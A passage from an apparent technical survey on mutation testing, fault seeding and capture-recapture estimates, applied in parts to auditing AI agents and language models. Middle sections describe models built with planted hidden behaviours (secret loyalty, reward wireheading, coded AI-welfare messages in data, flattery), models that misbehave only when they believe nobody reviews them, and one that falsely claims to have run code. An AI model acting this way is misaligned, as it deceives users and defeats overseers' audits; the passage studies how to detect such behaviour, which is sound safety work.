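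The discarded mutants aren't necessarily equivalent, because five pairs are too few to reveal a small or irregular effect, and one measure of performance can miss a change that another would detect. Jahan and colleagues designed their diagnostic tool to catch faults that disturb a network internally while its overall results look normal. By keeping only the mutants that consistently worsened those results, they probably removed some of the hardest cases the tool was meant for.

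The checks also took a lot of computing. They required 40,960 training runs, and the whole collection needed about 27,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, even though the largest network had only 125 million adjustable values, tiny by current standards.

### Checking that a mutated prompt takes effect

Changing an AI agent's instructions takes much less computation than retraining a network. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, mutated the prompts of four agents, language models that use software tools for jobs such as customer service or approving expenses. For each mutation, a language model rewrites the prompt to cause a chosen failure, such as letting a customer cancel an order without proving who they are. The model doing the rewriting does not see the tests later used to detect that failure.

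A mutated prompt may not change the agent's behavior. An agent can keep checking customers' identities even after someone has weakened the instruction to do so. Rehan therefore gave each mutated agent an activation probe, a test case designed to bring out the intended failure. For the identity check, the probe could be a request to cancel an order, with the failure confirmed if the agent used the cancellation tool without first using the verification tool. The probe only confirms that the mutation took effect, so it doesn't count as a kill. If the mutation still hadn't worked after five attempts, Rehan left it out of the score.

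Of the intended mutations, 87% took effect. Rehan compares dropping the others to filtering out equivalent mutants, but an equivalent mutant can't fail on any input, whereas here the agent had only passed the probes. Perhaps the original prompt makes the failure unlikely, or perhaps the probe tested for the wrong thing. Rehan acknowledges that some of the excluded mutations may have been blind spots, in which case the mutation score overstates how good the tests are.

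Chance can also produce a false kill. An agent's response to the same message can vary, so a test that fails on the mutated prompt might sometimes fail on the original too. Rehan recommends running each test 10 to 50 times before deploying an agent, but didn't do so in these experiments.

### Which planted behaviours are really there?

Researchers who train language models to have planted behaviours face the same problem. The AuditBench testbed includes a description of what each of its models should do. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) wanted to use 13 of these models to test a detection method that briefly retrains part of a model, so they first checked whether the models had the behaviours described.

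AuditBench tested each behaviour with trigger prompts that should bring it out. For example, one model is meant to give only favourable feedback to employees of the AI company Anthropic. In its trigger prompt, a user who claims to work at Anthropic asks for an opinion on a badly designed safety test. A second prompt is identical except that the user claims to work at OpenAI. Another language model graded how strongly each response showed the behaviour.

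Kane and colleagues had pre-registered two criteria, meaning that they fixed them before seeing the results:

- The model had to show the behaviour in more than 50% of its responses to trigger prompts.
- It had to show the behaviour much more often than Qwen3-14B, the ordinary model from which AuditBench's builders had made it. Specifically, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference had to be above 20 percentage points.

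A planted fault must meet the 50% requirement and also appear much more often than in the ordinary model, Qwen3-14B. If a model flattered users in 70% of responses and Qwen3-14B did so in 60%, the planted training would have added little. A model that misbehaved 40% of the time when Qwen3-14B never did would clearly have changed, but would still fall short of 50%.

Only 7 of the 13 models met both criteria. They included the one that praises Anthropic's employees, one that invents citations about AI safety and one that defends the dignity of inanimate objects. These are the six that failed:

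| Model | What it should do |
|---|---|
| AI-welfare data poisoning | Insert coded messages about AI welfare into synthetic data |
| Defer to users | Agree with users even when they are wrong |
| Flattery | Praise users consistently, in ways that seem plausible |
| Reward wireheading | Write flawed scoring rules that an AI could exploit |
| Secret loyalty | Subtly favour Russian interests in policy analysis |
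| Self-promotion | Subtly promote itself |

The descriptions suggest why some of them fell short. Ordinary language models often flatter people and give in to them, so a model trained to do so may not stand out. A model meant to be subtle about its loyalties may write answers that a grader can't distinguish from honest opinions. The check itself may also have caused some failures, since different trigger prompts or a different grader might have found more.

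If researchers skip this step, they may penalise an auditor for missing a behaviour that hardly exists. An auditor who examined the flattery model and reported nothing unusual might have been right. But dropping the six models also has a drawback, because the remaining seven have behaviours that are easy to bring out with the right prompt. Kane and colleagues report that their method succeeded on all seven, but this doesn't show that it would work on subtler behaviours.

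Planted behaviours can also overlap. Flattery, deference to users and the special treatment of Anthropic's employees all involve telling people what they want to hear. If every auditor who finds one of these behaviours also finds the others, the three models amount to little more than one test. A table of which auditors catch which models, like the one for `min`, would show this overlap.

### Rare triggers

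A planted behaviour that almost never appears closely resembles an equivalent mutant, because the model passes every test and an auditor who finds nothing gets a worse score. But the right prompt may still bring out the rare behaviour, while no input can expose an equivalent mutant.

Passing more tests makes a rare behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a model misbehaves on one in every 10,000 prompts of some type. An auditor who tries 1,000 of them has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If all 1,000 responses are fine, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. This calculation only covers prompts like the ones the auditor tried, so it can't rule out a trigger the auditor never thought of.

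Kane and colleagues built five models, each with a bad habit, such as ignoring obvious dangers in a user's plans, that it shows only when its standing instructions suggest that nobody reviews its answers. They tried ten ways of getting the models to reveal their habits without these instructions, and ran the same tests on control models that had no such habits. Each test collected 100 responses from each model. The two groups appeared to reveal bad habits at indistinguishable rates, so an auditor with only these responses would have no reason to suspect one group more than the other.

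The same thing happens with flaws that nobody planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. Kane and colleagues' test prompts did not elicit this, but another team had already found prompts that do through a large automated search.

Researchers who plant a behaviour have an advantage here because they know its trigger. They can use it to check that the behaviour exists, then measure how often the behaviour appears without the trigger. If it doesn't appear even with the trigger, they shouldn't penalise an auditor for missing it. If it appears only with the trigger, it still belongs in the testbed. They should publish the rates with and without the trigger beside the auditors' results, because missing a behaviour that shows up in half of ordinary conversations is a much worse failure than missing one that depends on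 a particular sentence in the instructions.

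## Turning detections into a score and an estimate of what was missed

Suppose a mutation tool makes 100 mutants of a program and the tests kill 70 of them. Of the 30 survivors, 10 are equivalent to the original program. Any tests that killed a particular 12 of the other 90 mutants would kill all 90, but the current tests kill only 6 of those 12. The tester can correctly calculate the score as 70% (70 of 100), 78% (70 of 90) or 50% (6 of 12).

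### Three scores for one test suite

Calculating the 70% takes no judgement, because it only counts the mutants that the tests killed. It is a lower limit on the correct score, since some of the 30 survivors may be equivalent mutants, which no test can kill. If all 30 were equivalent, the score should be 100%. Until someone examines the survivors, the correct score could be anywhere between 70% and 100%.

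The mutation score is 70/90, or 78%, which leaves out the ten equivalent mutants. The tests caught 78% of the mutants that some test could catch, and each of the 20 remaining survivors marks something the tests don't check. The score's accuracy depends on identifying the equivalent mutants correctly. If five of the ten were really faults that the tester misjudged, the score should have been 70/95, or 74%.

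The 50% is the score on a minimal set, which leaves out duplicates and any mutant that another one subsumes. It means that the tests meet half of the distinct requirements that the mutants represent. The score falls because the overlap among the mutants is uneven. Only 6 of the 70 killed mutants are in the minimal set, so the other 64 raised the score on the full set without adding any new requirements.

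Overlap can also change which of two suites looks better. Of the four killable mutants of `min` in the earlier table, the test `min(1, 2)` kills three and scores 75%, while `min(2, 1)` kills two and scores 50%. Without the redundant mutants, only two remain, and each test kills one of them, so both score 50%.

Papadakis and colleagues point out that nobody can predict how much redundancy a tool will produce in a given program, which makes the ordinary score hard to interpret. Test suites that score 78% in two different projects may differ considerably in strength. The minimal set is fairer, but it takes more work. To find out which surviving mutants overlap, the tester needs tests from outside the suite under examination that kill them. With only 12 mutants left, each one also changes the score by more than eight percentage points.

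A score also depends on the definition of a kill. Papadakis and colleagues distinguish strong killing, which requires the mutant's output to differ from the original's, from weak killing, which requires only that the program's internal state differ just after the changed code runs. The input `min(5, 5)` sends the `a <= b` mutant down a different branch from the original, so it kills the mutant weakly, even though no input can kill it strongly. A tool that counts weak kills can therefore give credit for catching a mutant whose output never differs from the original's.

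When a program has too many mutants to run, testers often draw a random sample. Jia and Harman describe experiments in which a 10% sample was only 16% less effective than the full set, as measured by mutation score. But a small sample makes the score less precise. If a suite would kill 78% of a very large collection of mutants, its score on 100 drawn at random will usually fall between 70% and 86%, so a rise of a few points from one sample to the next may be due to chance.

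### A blinded audit with clean models

In mutation testing, a test's failure on a mutant counts as a kill only if the test passes on the original program, so a test that always fails scores nothing. An auditor who writes a report has no such restriction, and could achieve 100% recall with useless reports that list every conceivable problem for every model.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a test that shows how far a high recall can mislead. They used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train models that predict a patient's risk of death, or of death or dependency, within six months. There were four kinds of model for each of the two outcomes, which made eight clean models. They then made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy:

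- **An under-predicted subgroup.** The model gives too low a risk to patients who meet two or three conditions, such as being over 75 and having a particular symptom. Someone whose predicted risk should be 50% gets 27%.
- **A reversed risk factor.** Something known to make the outlook worse, such as drowsiness, lowers the predicted risk.
- **An implausible step.** The predicted risk jumps or drops at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

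The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It couldn't see inside the 32 models, but it could write code that sent them invented patients and read back the predictions. It audited each model three times in separate sessions, typically making about 12 calls to its tool in 16 minutes. Its instructions named the three kinds of problem without mentioning that anyone had planted some. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for marking the reports before the first audit. To get credit for a step, for example, the auditor had to name the right variable, the right direction and a cut-off close to the true one.

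They also had to keep the answers hidden. In an early version of the tool, the error message after a failed call exposed the layer of code that added the flaw. They fixed this before the first audit. Afterwards, they reviewed the tool calls for attempts to look inside the models and found none in the audits that relied on predictions alone.

Judged only by recall, GPT-6 Astra is an excellent auditor. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models (96%). All three misses were on the same model, which had the weakest risk-factor reversal in the set.

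But it reported 1,132 problems in all. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them by querying the models, and 655, or 60%, failed the check they had set in advance. They had expected no more than 10% to fail. A reported step or subgroup passed only if it changed the model's output by a minimum amount, and a reported reversal only if the factor pointed the wrong way on average. Many of the reports were about smaller effects, or about what a model did for one type of patient. When Liu and Yang went back over the failures, they sorted them into three groups:

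| Result | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: real, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true for some patients only | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

The precision calculated from the same replies depends heavily on what counts as a correct report. About 6% of the reports were correct if only the planted flaw counts, and 40% were correct under the rule set in advance. The figure rises to 85% if small and local irregularities also count, though Liu and Yang chose the limits for those groups after seeing the results. Someone deciding whether to use the auditor would want to know both that it seldom made things up and that most of what it reported was trivial.

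### Clean controls and unplanted flaws

GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of the eight clean models, and it listed more problems on average for clean models (17.3) than for flawed ones (10.0). Whether the auditor reported anything was therefore almost no guide to whether a model had a planted flaw. If Liu and Yang had tested only flawed models, readers would have had nothing to compare the 96% with.

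The order of the list helped a little. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful audits, so a reader who looked only at the top item would have caught nearly all of these flaws. But the reports on clean models also had a top item, and a person reading one report can't know which kind of model it came from. For the clean models, the top item passed the check in only 6 audits. In 11, Liu and Yang did not find the reported problem in the model, although it might have held for the patient profile that the auditor had made up.

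Any test of an auditor therefore needs clean controls and a count of false alarms on both flawed and clean targets. But "clean" only means that nobody planted a flaw. Some of Liu and Yang's models build their predictions out of many small steps, so a careful auditor will find steps in them. The auditor reported about 19 and 22 problems per audit for the two kinds of model that work this way, and 1.5 for the simplest kind.

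Experimenters should also expect real flaws that nobody planted. Of the 434 reports that passed the check, at least 69 described a planted flaw, one for each successful audit. Up to 365 described something else, nearly all of them steps. Scoring against a list of only the planted flaws would have counted all of these as mistakes. Liu and Yang avoided this by checking each report against the model, which a program can do with a few more queries.

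By the same check, the auditor was almost never right about risk factors pointing the wrong way outside the planted flaws. It reported 113 checkable cases of this problem, and 22 met the standard set in advance. At least 21 of those 22 were planted reversals.

Long lists also contain some lucky hits, and a good experiment measures how many to expect. In another part of the study, GPT-6 Astra listed relationships in the clean models that it rated medically surprising, and Liu and Yang tested whether these held for patients who joined the trial later. Of the 601 relationships, 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables, so chance could account for about half of the hits.

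Comparing the language model with a simpler method is also useful. Liu and Yang wrote an ordinary script to search for the three kinds of flaw. It found all 24, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They wrote the script knowing what they had planted, gave it a list of established risk factors, and had it measure effects in the same way as the check. They also improved it after an early version found no planted subgroups in a trial on simulated data. But the language model had help too, since its instructions named the three kinds of problem. The experiment shows that both can find large flaws of a known kind, but not whether the language model would notice a kind that nobody had described to it, and finding such flaws is the main reason for wanting a general auditor.

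### Repeated runs on the same model

The 72 audits of flawed models provide much less evidence than 72 independent audits would, because GPT-6 Astra either found the flaw in all three audits of a model or missed it in all three. The second and third audits of each model added almost no evidence about how well GPT-6 Astra would detect a new flaw.

Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. With *n* runs in total, *m* runs on each model and a correlation of ρ between runs on the same model, it is

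*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If the runs were unrelated, ρ would be 0 and the effective sample size would be 72. Here ρ was 1, so the effective sample size is 72 / (1 + 2) = 24, the number of flawed models. The 95% confidence interval for recall is then 80% to 99%. Treating the runs as independent would give about 88% to 99%, which makes the auditor look more dependable than the evidence justifies.

Repeated runs are still useful because an experimenter can't know in advance that they will agree. When they disagree, the rule for combining them has a large effect on the score. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, Xue (2026) used the language model deepseek-v4-pro to look for a broken rule in an AI agent's logs. With a single answer per log, it identified the target fault 30% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers raised this to 50%, and counting a success if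 any of the three identified the fault would have given 88%. The any-of-three rule can only raise recall, since each extra attempt is another chance to find the fault, but it also lets through every false alarm from any attempt.

### When one target has several defects

A mutant usually contains one change, and each of Liu and Yang's flawed models contained one planted flaw. Real programs and models can have several faults at once. Xue tested whether recall measured on one defect carries over to two, using logs from a simulated trading agent and from an agent that operates software tools.

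Each log came in three versions. In one set, the rules capped any single holding at 35% of the portfolio, and the clean version followed them. The one-defect version showed an approved holding of 56%, with no record that anyone had applied the cap. The two-defect version also showed that the agent had asked for only 28%, so something had changed the request without recording it, which broke a second rule. Xue made 100 such sets and gave all 300 logs to two language models, telling them that a log might contain no defects, one or several.

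The two-defect version also contained the defect from the one-defect version, but the auditors often stopped reporting it. Recall on that defect fell in five of the six combinations of auditor and log type, and three of the drops were too large to attribute to chance. The median change was a drop of 27 percentage points. The largest drop was from 100% to 48%, for the auditor glm-5 on the tool logs. Recall rose only for deepseek-v4-pro on the same logs, from 90% to 95%.

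| | deepseek-v4-pro | glm-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-defect logs where it reported both defects | 78 of 100 | 23 of 100 |
| Two-defect logs where it reported both and nothing else | 21 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| One-defect logs where it reported exactly that defect | 7 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
| Clean logs where it reported a defect | 98 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Share of all its findings that were correct | 15% | 20% |

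Which auditor is better depends on the row. Deepseek-v4-pro found both defects far more often, but it also reported defects in 98 of the 100 clean logs. Glm-5 more often got the whole answer right, mainly because it could correctly report that a clean log had no defects. On 62 of the two-defect logs, it reported the unrecorded change but not the broken cap. Xue's data don't show why, but perhaps it treated one explanation for an odd-looking entry as sufficient.

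This is quite unlike the result for mutants, where tests that killed two changes separately also killed about 99% of the combinations. Either fault can make a test fail, which is all the test has to do, whereas an auditor has to name each fault. Researchers who plant one flaw per model may therefore overestimate how much an auditor would find in a model with several, though Xue tried only one type of combination and two auditors.

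Xue also had to correct the answer key. In the original test, planting a single defect sometimes broke two rules, but the key listed only one, so an auditor who reported the other lost marks for a correct answer. For the new version, Xue accepted a log only if separately written checking programs found exactly the violations in the key. The older instructions also told auditors that exactly one record or step was defective, which may have discouraged them from reporting more. On those older logs, naming the rule to check raised recall from 30% to 83% for one auditor and from 32% to 93% for the other, so recall depends on the instructions as well as the auditor.

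### Mills's estimate of the faults that remain

So far the scores describe how well tests or auditors did on faults that somebody already knew about. Mills's method uses them to estimate how many unknown faults are left. If testers find real faults at the same rate as planted ones, then

total real faults = real faults found × faults planted ÷ planted faults found

Suppose a team plants 50 faults and its testers find 40 of them, along with 24 real ones. They have found 80% of the planted faults. If the 24 are also 80% of the real faults, there were 24 × 50 ÷ 40 = 30 to begin with, and 6 remain. (Ten planted faults also remain. The teaching page *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* passes on a warning from a standard guide to software engineering that whoever inserts faults risks leaving them there.)

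The estimate of remaining faults depends heavily on the assumption that testers find real and seeded faults at the same rate. If real faults are harder to spot and testers find them at half the rate of seeded ones, the 24 they found are only 40% of the total. That would mean there were 60 real faults and 36 remain.

| Rate of finding real faults, compared with planted ones | Share of real faults found | Total real faults | Remaining |
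|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 80% | 30 | 6 |
| Three quarters | 60% | 40 | 16 |
| Half | 40% | 60 | 36 |
| One quarter | 20% | 120 | 96 |

Halving the rate doubles the estimated total but multiplies the remainder by six, and the remainder is what the team wants to know before it releases the program. Luck in finding the planted faults changes the estimate much less. If the testers' true chance of finding each planted fault is 80%, they will usually find between 35 and 45 of the 50, and the estimated remainder will range from about 3 to 10. Planting more faults narrows that range but does not correct for a difference in difficulty between planted and real faults. The planted faults alone cannot reveal such a difference either, because the team would see the same counts, 40 and 24, in every row of the table.

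### Using two reviewers instead

Real faults can be used in place of planted ones, an idea that *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* credits to M. Hyman. Two people debug the same program separately, and the overlap between the lists of faults they find shows how thorough they were. Biologists call the equivalent method capture-recapture, because the animals they mark come from an earlier catch.

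Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 faults, the second finds 25, and 5 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 5 of the first one's 20, or a quarter. If the second reviewer also found a quarter of all the faults, the program has 100. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap.

When the overlap is small, one fault more or less changes the estimate a lot. With 4 faults in common it would be 125, with 5 it would be 100, and with 6 it would be 83, with no possible values in between. If the lists had nothing in common, the formula would divide by zero. The Air Force report also considers an adjusted version that always gives an answer. It adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which gives 108, 90 and 77 for overlaps of 4, 5 and 6, and 545 for an overlap of zero.

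The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. It also assumes that fixing one fault doesn't create another, and that the reviewers' changes don't differ so much that they end up debugging two different programs. The report takes the last two assumptions for granted but discusses what happens when some faults are harder to find than others. Two invented cases show that this can make the estimate too high or too low.

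Suppose a program has 100 faults, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each of two reviewers finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 45 in total. On average, both reviewers will find the same 32 easy faults and 0.5 hard ones, so the estimated total is 45 × 45 ÷ 32.5, or about 62. The estimate is too low because both reviewers find mostly easy faults, and the large overlap makes them look more thorough than they are.

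Now suppose that no fault is inherently harder to find than another, but the reviewers have different skills. One finds 80% of the 50 calculation faults and 10% of the 50 display faults, and the other does the reverse. Each still finds 45 faults, but only about 8 are on both lists, so the estimate rises to about 253. The program has 100 faults in both examples and the reviewers find the same number each, but the estimates are 62 and 253.

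The Air Force report's remedy is to sort the faults by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each category. In the case with easy and hard faults, the estimate for the easy ones is 40 × 40 ÷ 32 = 50, which is right. For the hard ones, each reviewer found 5, and the expected overlap of half a fault would also give 50. But the actual overlap will nearly always be zero or one, which gives either no estimate or 25. The method therefore has the least data on the hard faults, where the team most needs the correction.

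Reviewers with the same blind spots are the more worrying case for AI auditors. Two runs of GPT-6 Astra in Liu and Yang's experiment would each have found the same 23 planted flaws. The capture-recapture estimate of the total would then be 23 × 23 ÷ 23 = 23, which implies that none were missed, but there were 24.

### Testing the assumptions

Knight and Ammann (1985) tested the assumptions behind Mills's method in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*. They started with 17 Pascal programs that different people had written independently to do the same job. From these they made 408 versions, each with one planted error. They measured how hard each error was to find by its mean time to failure, which is the average number of runs before the error makes the program fail.

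*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, a summary of the experiment, discusses three assumptions. The most important one for the estimate is that planted and real errors are about equally hard to find, and the paper interprets the results as supporting it. Some planted errors produced by simple methods were extremely hard to find, as were some of the programmers' own errors.

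That is encouraging evidence that planted errors need not be easy to find, but it only weakly supports the formula. Two groups of errors can both include some very hard cases and still differ greatly in average difficulty, and a twofold difference in how often testers find them is enough to raise the number of remaining faults from 6 to 36.

The other two assumptions failed. Errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, which undermines any attempt to correct the estimate by sorting errors into types, unless the types happen to match difficulty. Errors also interfered with one another, because a planted error occasionally corrected a real one. For example, if a programmer wrote `<` where the program needed `<=`, a mutation operator could undo the mistake. According to the summary, seeding can still be useful if the underlying model takes these results into account.

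### When the auditor finds nothing

Similarly, if an auditor examines a language model for one serious flaw and reports nothing, the probability that the flaw is present anyway depends on how likely it was before the audit and on the auditor's recall for flaws of that kind.

If 20 of 100 models have the flaw, an auditor with 90% recall and no false alarms will find it in 18 and miss it in 2. The auditor will also correctly report no flaw in the other 80 models, so 2 of the 82 reports of no flaw will be wrong. A model reported to have no flaw therefore still has a 2.4% chance of having it.

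Now suppose the 90% came from planted flaws, and recall on real ones is only 40%. The auditor misses 12 of the 20 flawed models and is silent on 92 in total. The chance that a silent report is wrong is 12 in 92, or 13%. With a prior probability of *p* and a recall of *r*, the general formula is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*)

With a recall of 40%, the audit lowers the risk only from 20% to 13%. Anyone who relied on the planted-flaw score would have estimated the risk at 2.4%.

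The assumed share of models that have the flaw before any audit matters just as much as recall. For AI models this starting figure is mostly guesswork, and the audit can't supply it. If half of all models had the flaw, an audit that found nothing would leave a 9% chance that the model has it at 90% recall, and a 38% chance at 40% recall.

False alarms can make silent reports rarer without making them less reliable. Suppose the auditor with 90% recall also raises false alarms on half of all models, whether or not they have the flaw. It is then silent on 40 of the 80 sound models and on 1 of the 2 flawed models it would otherwise have passed. That leaves 41 silent reports, half as many as before, and one of them is wrong, so the error rate is still 2.4%.

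GPT-6 Astra listed problems in 21 of 24 audits of clean models. An auditor with that false-alarm rate would flag 70 of the 80 sound models here and nearly all of the 20 flawed ones, so an alarm would raise the chance of a flaw from 20% to only about 22%. Someone would have to check the individual reports to learn more.

Repeating an audit that found nothing can help only to the extent that the runs are independent. With a recall of 40%, three independent audits would all miss a flaw about 22% of the time, so finding nothing in all three would lower the risk that a flaw is present from 20% to 5%. If the runs always agree, as they did on Liu and Yang's planted flaws, the second and third audits add no information, and the risk stays at 13%, where it was after the first.

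## Comparing planted faults with real ones

Mills's estimate and the risk that remains after a clean audit both depend on how planted faults compare with real ones. Software researchers can make this comparison using bugs that programmers have already fixed.

### How a validity study works

René Just and colleagues describe the procedure in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, a 2014 paper with the same title as the lecture notes that the `min` example comes from. They searched the histories of five open-source Java programs, totalling 321,000 lines of code, for changes that a developer had labelled as bug fixes. Each change gives a pair of versions, one from just before it and one from just after.

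Most of the pairs were unusable. In some, the earlier version wouldn't compile with the later version's tests. In others, no test passed on the later version and failed on the earlier one, or a test did so for reasons unrelated to the bug. Developers also tend to tidy their code or add features in the same change as a fix, so two of the researchers reviewed every remaining fix and separated the unrelated edits from it. They then put only the fault back into the repaired program, so the two versions differed by exactly one bug fix.

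| Stage | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| A developer labelled the change as a bug fix | 1,179 |
| Both versions compile | 836 |
| At least one test reproduces the fault | 437 |
| The fix stands alone | 357 |

Defects4J began with these 357 bugs. Just and colleagues made about 230,000 mutants of the repaired versions, changing only the classes (units of Java code) that each fix had changed. Mutants from the rest of a large program would have far outnumbered the few near the fault.

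The comparison also needs many test suites of varying quality, since a single suite can't show whether suites with better scores are also better at finding faults. Some of the study's suites came from the developers' own tests. Automatic test generators produced another 35,141, which together caught 198 of the 357 faults.

### Average detection rates

In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) had earlier asked the simpler question of whether a typical test suite catches the same share of mutants as of real faults. They used Space, a C program of about 6,000 lines from the European Space Agency, which came with 13,585 tests and 38 faults that people had corrected during testing and use. They drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each and ran them on the faults and on a tenth of the mutants. The median suite caught 75% of the mutants and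 76% of the real faults.

They did the same with seven much smaller programs that contained hand-written faults instead of real ones. In every program, the average suite caught a smaller share of the faults than of the mutants, by between 6 and 34 percentage points. Judging by these results, mutants were about as hard to catch as real faults, while hand-written faults were harder.

Ten people wrote those faults and were told to make them as realistic as possible. The researchers who assembled the collection then discarded about 38% of the original faults because at least 350 tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to catch. The difficulty of the remaining faults therefore reflects this filtering as well as the writers' idea of a realistic bug. Andrews and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants difficult faults should filter mutants in the same way, because another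 laboratory could then repeat the whole procedure.

One weakness of the study is that none of the eight programs had both real and hand-written faults. Space is more than ten times as long as any of the others, so program size might account for some of the difference. Andrews and colleagues checked for this and found that single tests caught the mutants in Space less often than those in most of the small programs, but caught its real faults more often than the hand-written ones in the other programs. If Space had simply come with better tests, both figures should have been higher.

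Even if the averages match perfectly, the suites that catch the most mutants might not be the ones that catch the most real faults. According to Just and colleagues, Namin and Kakarla repeated the experiment on Space with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults.

### Coupling

Just and colleagues studied individual faults. Most developers who fix a bug also add or strengthen a test so that the bug can't return unnoticed. This gives two test suites that differ by one test, and only the suite with that test catches the fault. If the test also kills a mutant that the rest of the suite leaves alive, Just and colleagues count the fault as coupled to that mutant. The surviving mutant would have revealed the gap in the tests before anyone knew about the bug.

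By this measure, 262 of the 357 faults (73%) were coupled to at least one mutant. The measure uses "coupled" loosely, as Wang and colleagues do, because a developer might have killed the mutant with some other test and still missed the bug.

Some of the effect comes from running new code. There were 480 pairs of suites, because some faults had several tests that caught them. In 222 pairs, the extra test ran lines that no other test had run, and in 94% of these it killed new mutants, 28 on average. In the other 258 pairs, it ran only lines the suite already covered, and in 59% of these it killed new mutants, two on average. An ordinary coverage report would have revealed many of the gaps in the first group, so the second group is a better guide to what mutation testing adds.

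Just and colleagues examined the 95 uncoupled faults by hand. They judged that 32 could be coupled to mutants if tools had stronger or additional operators. In one, for example, the programmer had called `indexOf`, which finds the first dot in a name, instead of `lastIndexOf`. In another, the programmer forgot to convert special characters before putting text on a web page. For the remaining 63, more than one in six of all the faults, they could think of no suitable operator:

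| Kind of fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | 37 | The fix reworks or replaces the method |
| Unwanted code | 7 | The fix deletes a special case |
| Wrong but similar method | 5 | The program calls `getPct` instead of `getCumPct` |
| Numerical error | 4 | The program tests whether `u * v` is zero |
| Dependence on context | 4 | One part of the program skips a check that exists elsewhere |
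| Broken assumption of a library | 3 | A lookup table has keys that Java can't compare reliably |
| One particular wrong value | 3 | A table lists the wrong accented letter |

The numerical error shows why a tiny fault can have no mutant. The programmer wanted to know whether `u` or `v` was zero and tested their product instead. With 32-bit integers, 65,536 times 65,536 overflows to zero, so the program goes wrong on two numbers that are far from zero. A test needs very particular inputs to catch this, but it can kill the ordinary mutants of the line without them.

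Mutants can also fail to represent real faults that depend on context. In one case, a utility method checked for missing data, but another part of the program read the data directly and skipped the check. Other tests had already killed every mutant in the utility method, so the test that exposed the bug killed no additional mutants.

Some of these limits have probably loosened since 2014. A rule that replaced every method name with every alternative would produce an unmanageable number of mutants, but a language model can pick the one or two names that a programmer might confuse. It's much less clear how any tool would anticipate a wrong algorithm.

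In *Does Mutation Testing Improve Testing Practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants at Google, together with past fixes of high-priority faults, and concluded that mutants are coupled to real faults there too. If mutation testing had been in use when programmers introduced the faults, it could have shown them a surviving mutant that pointed to the problem. The programmers might not have acted on it, although the study also found that developers who used mutation testing wrote more tests.

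### The effect of test suite size

Just and colleagues used the generated suites to check whether suites with higher mutation scores are more likely to catch a fault. For 194 faults, some suites caught the fault and others didn't. In 182 of these cases, the suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison used only mutants in code that both suites ran. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection was usually moderate or strong.

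They didn't account for the number of tests in each suite. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) showed how much this matters. A larger suite kills more mutants and finds more faults simply because it has more tests. Suppose suites of 10 tests score about 40% and catch a certain fault one time in five, while suites of 100 tests score about 80% and catch it four times in five. Together, the two groups produce a strong correlation between score and fault detection, but among suites of the same size, those with slightly higher scores may be no better at catching the fault.

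One study used 231 of the Defects4J faults and 68 faults from four C programs, and drew 10,000 test suites at random for each size tested. With suites of mixed sizes, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When suite size was held constant, these correlations fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

Part of that drop may come from the design. Random suites of the same size from the same collection of tests tend to have similar mutation scores, and with so little variation, a correlation is hard to detect. On Space, half of the 100-test suites that Andrews and colleagues drew had scores between 74% and 77%. Teams also usually raise their scores by adding tests, so holding size constant excludes much of what they do to improve a suite.

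Papadakis and colleagues then compared the top 10% of suites by mutation score with all suites of the same size. For 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults, the top suites were significantly more likely to catch the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. For the other faults there was no clear benefit. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection can be weak despite these gains if most of them come at the highest scores, a pattern some earlier studies had also found. Testers can therefore expect to catch more real faults if they kill nearly all the mutants, but comparing a suite that scores 60% with one that scores 65% tells a researcher very little.

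Real faults can be coupled to mutants even though mutation score correlates only weakly with fault detection, because so few mutants resemble any given fault. Papadakis and colleagues compared the tests that killed each mutant with the tests that caught the fault, on the same 0-to-100% closeness scale used earlier for model-written mutants. Half of the faults had at least one mutant with a closeness of 90% or more, but only about 1% of all mutants were above 50%. Suppose a program has 1,000 killable mutants, two of which are coupled to a fault. The score then depends mostly on the other 998, which are unrelated to the fault. A suite that kills 850 mutants but neither of the coupled two scores 85% and may well miss the fault, while a suite that kills 800, including both, scores 80% and catches it.

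The study may overstate how well mutants represent real faults, because Papadakis and colleagues, like Just and colleagues, mutated the repaired programs, whereas a developer has only the faulty program. In the discount-code example, only the repaired program has a date check for a mutation operator to delete. Papadakis and colleagues accept that results could differ on faulty programs, though they cite earlier work in which coupling changed little between the two versions.

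### Ranking techniques

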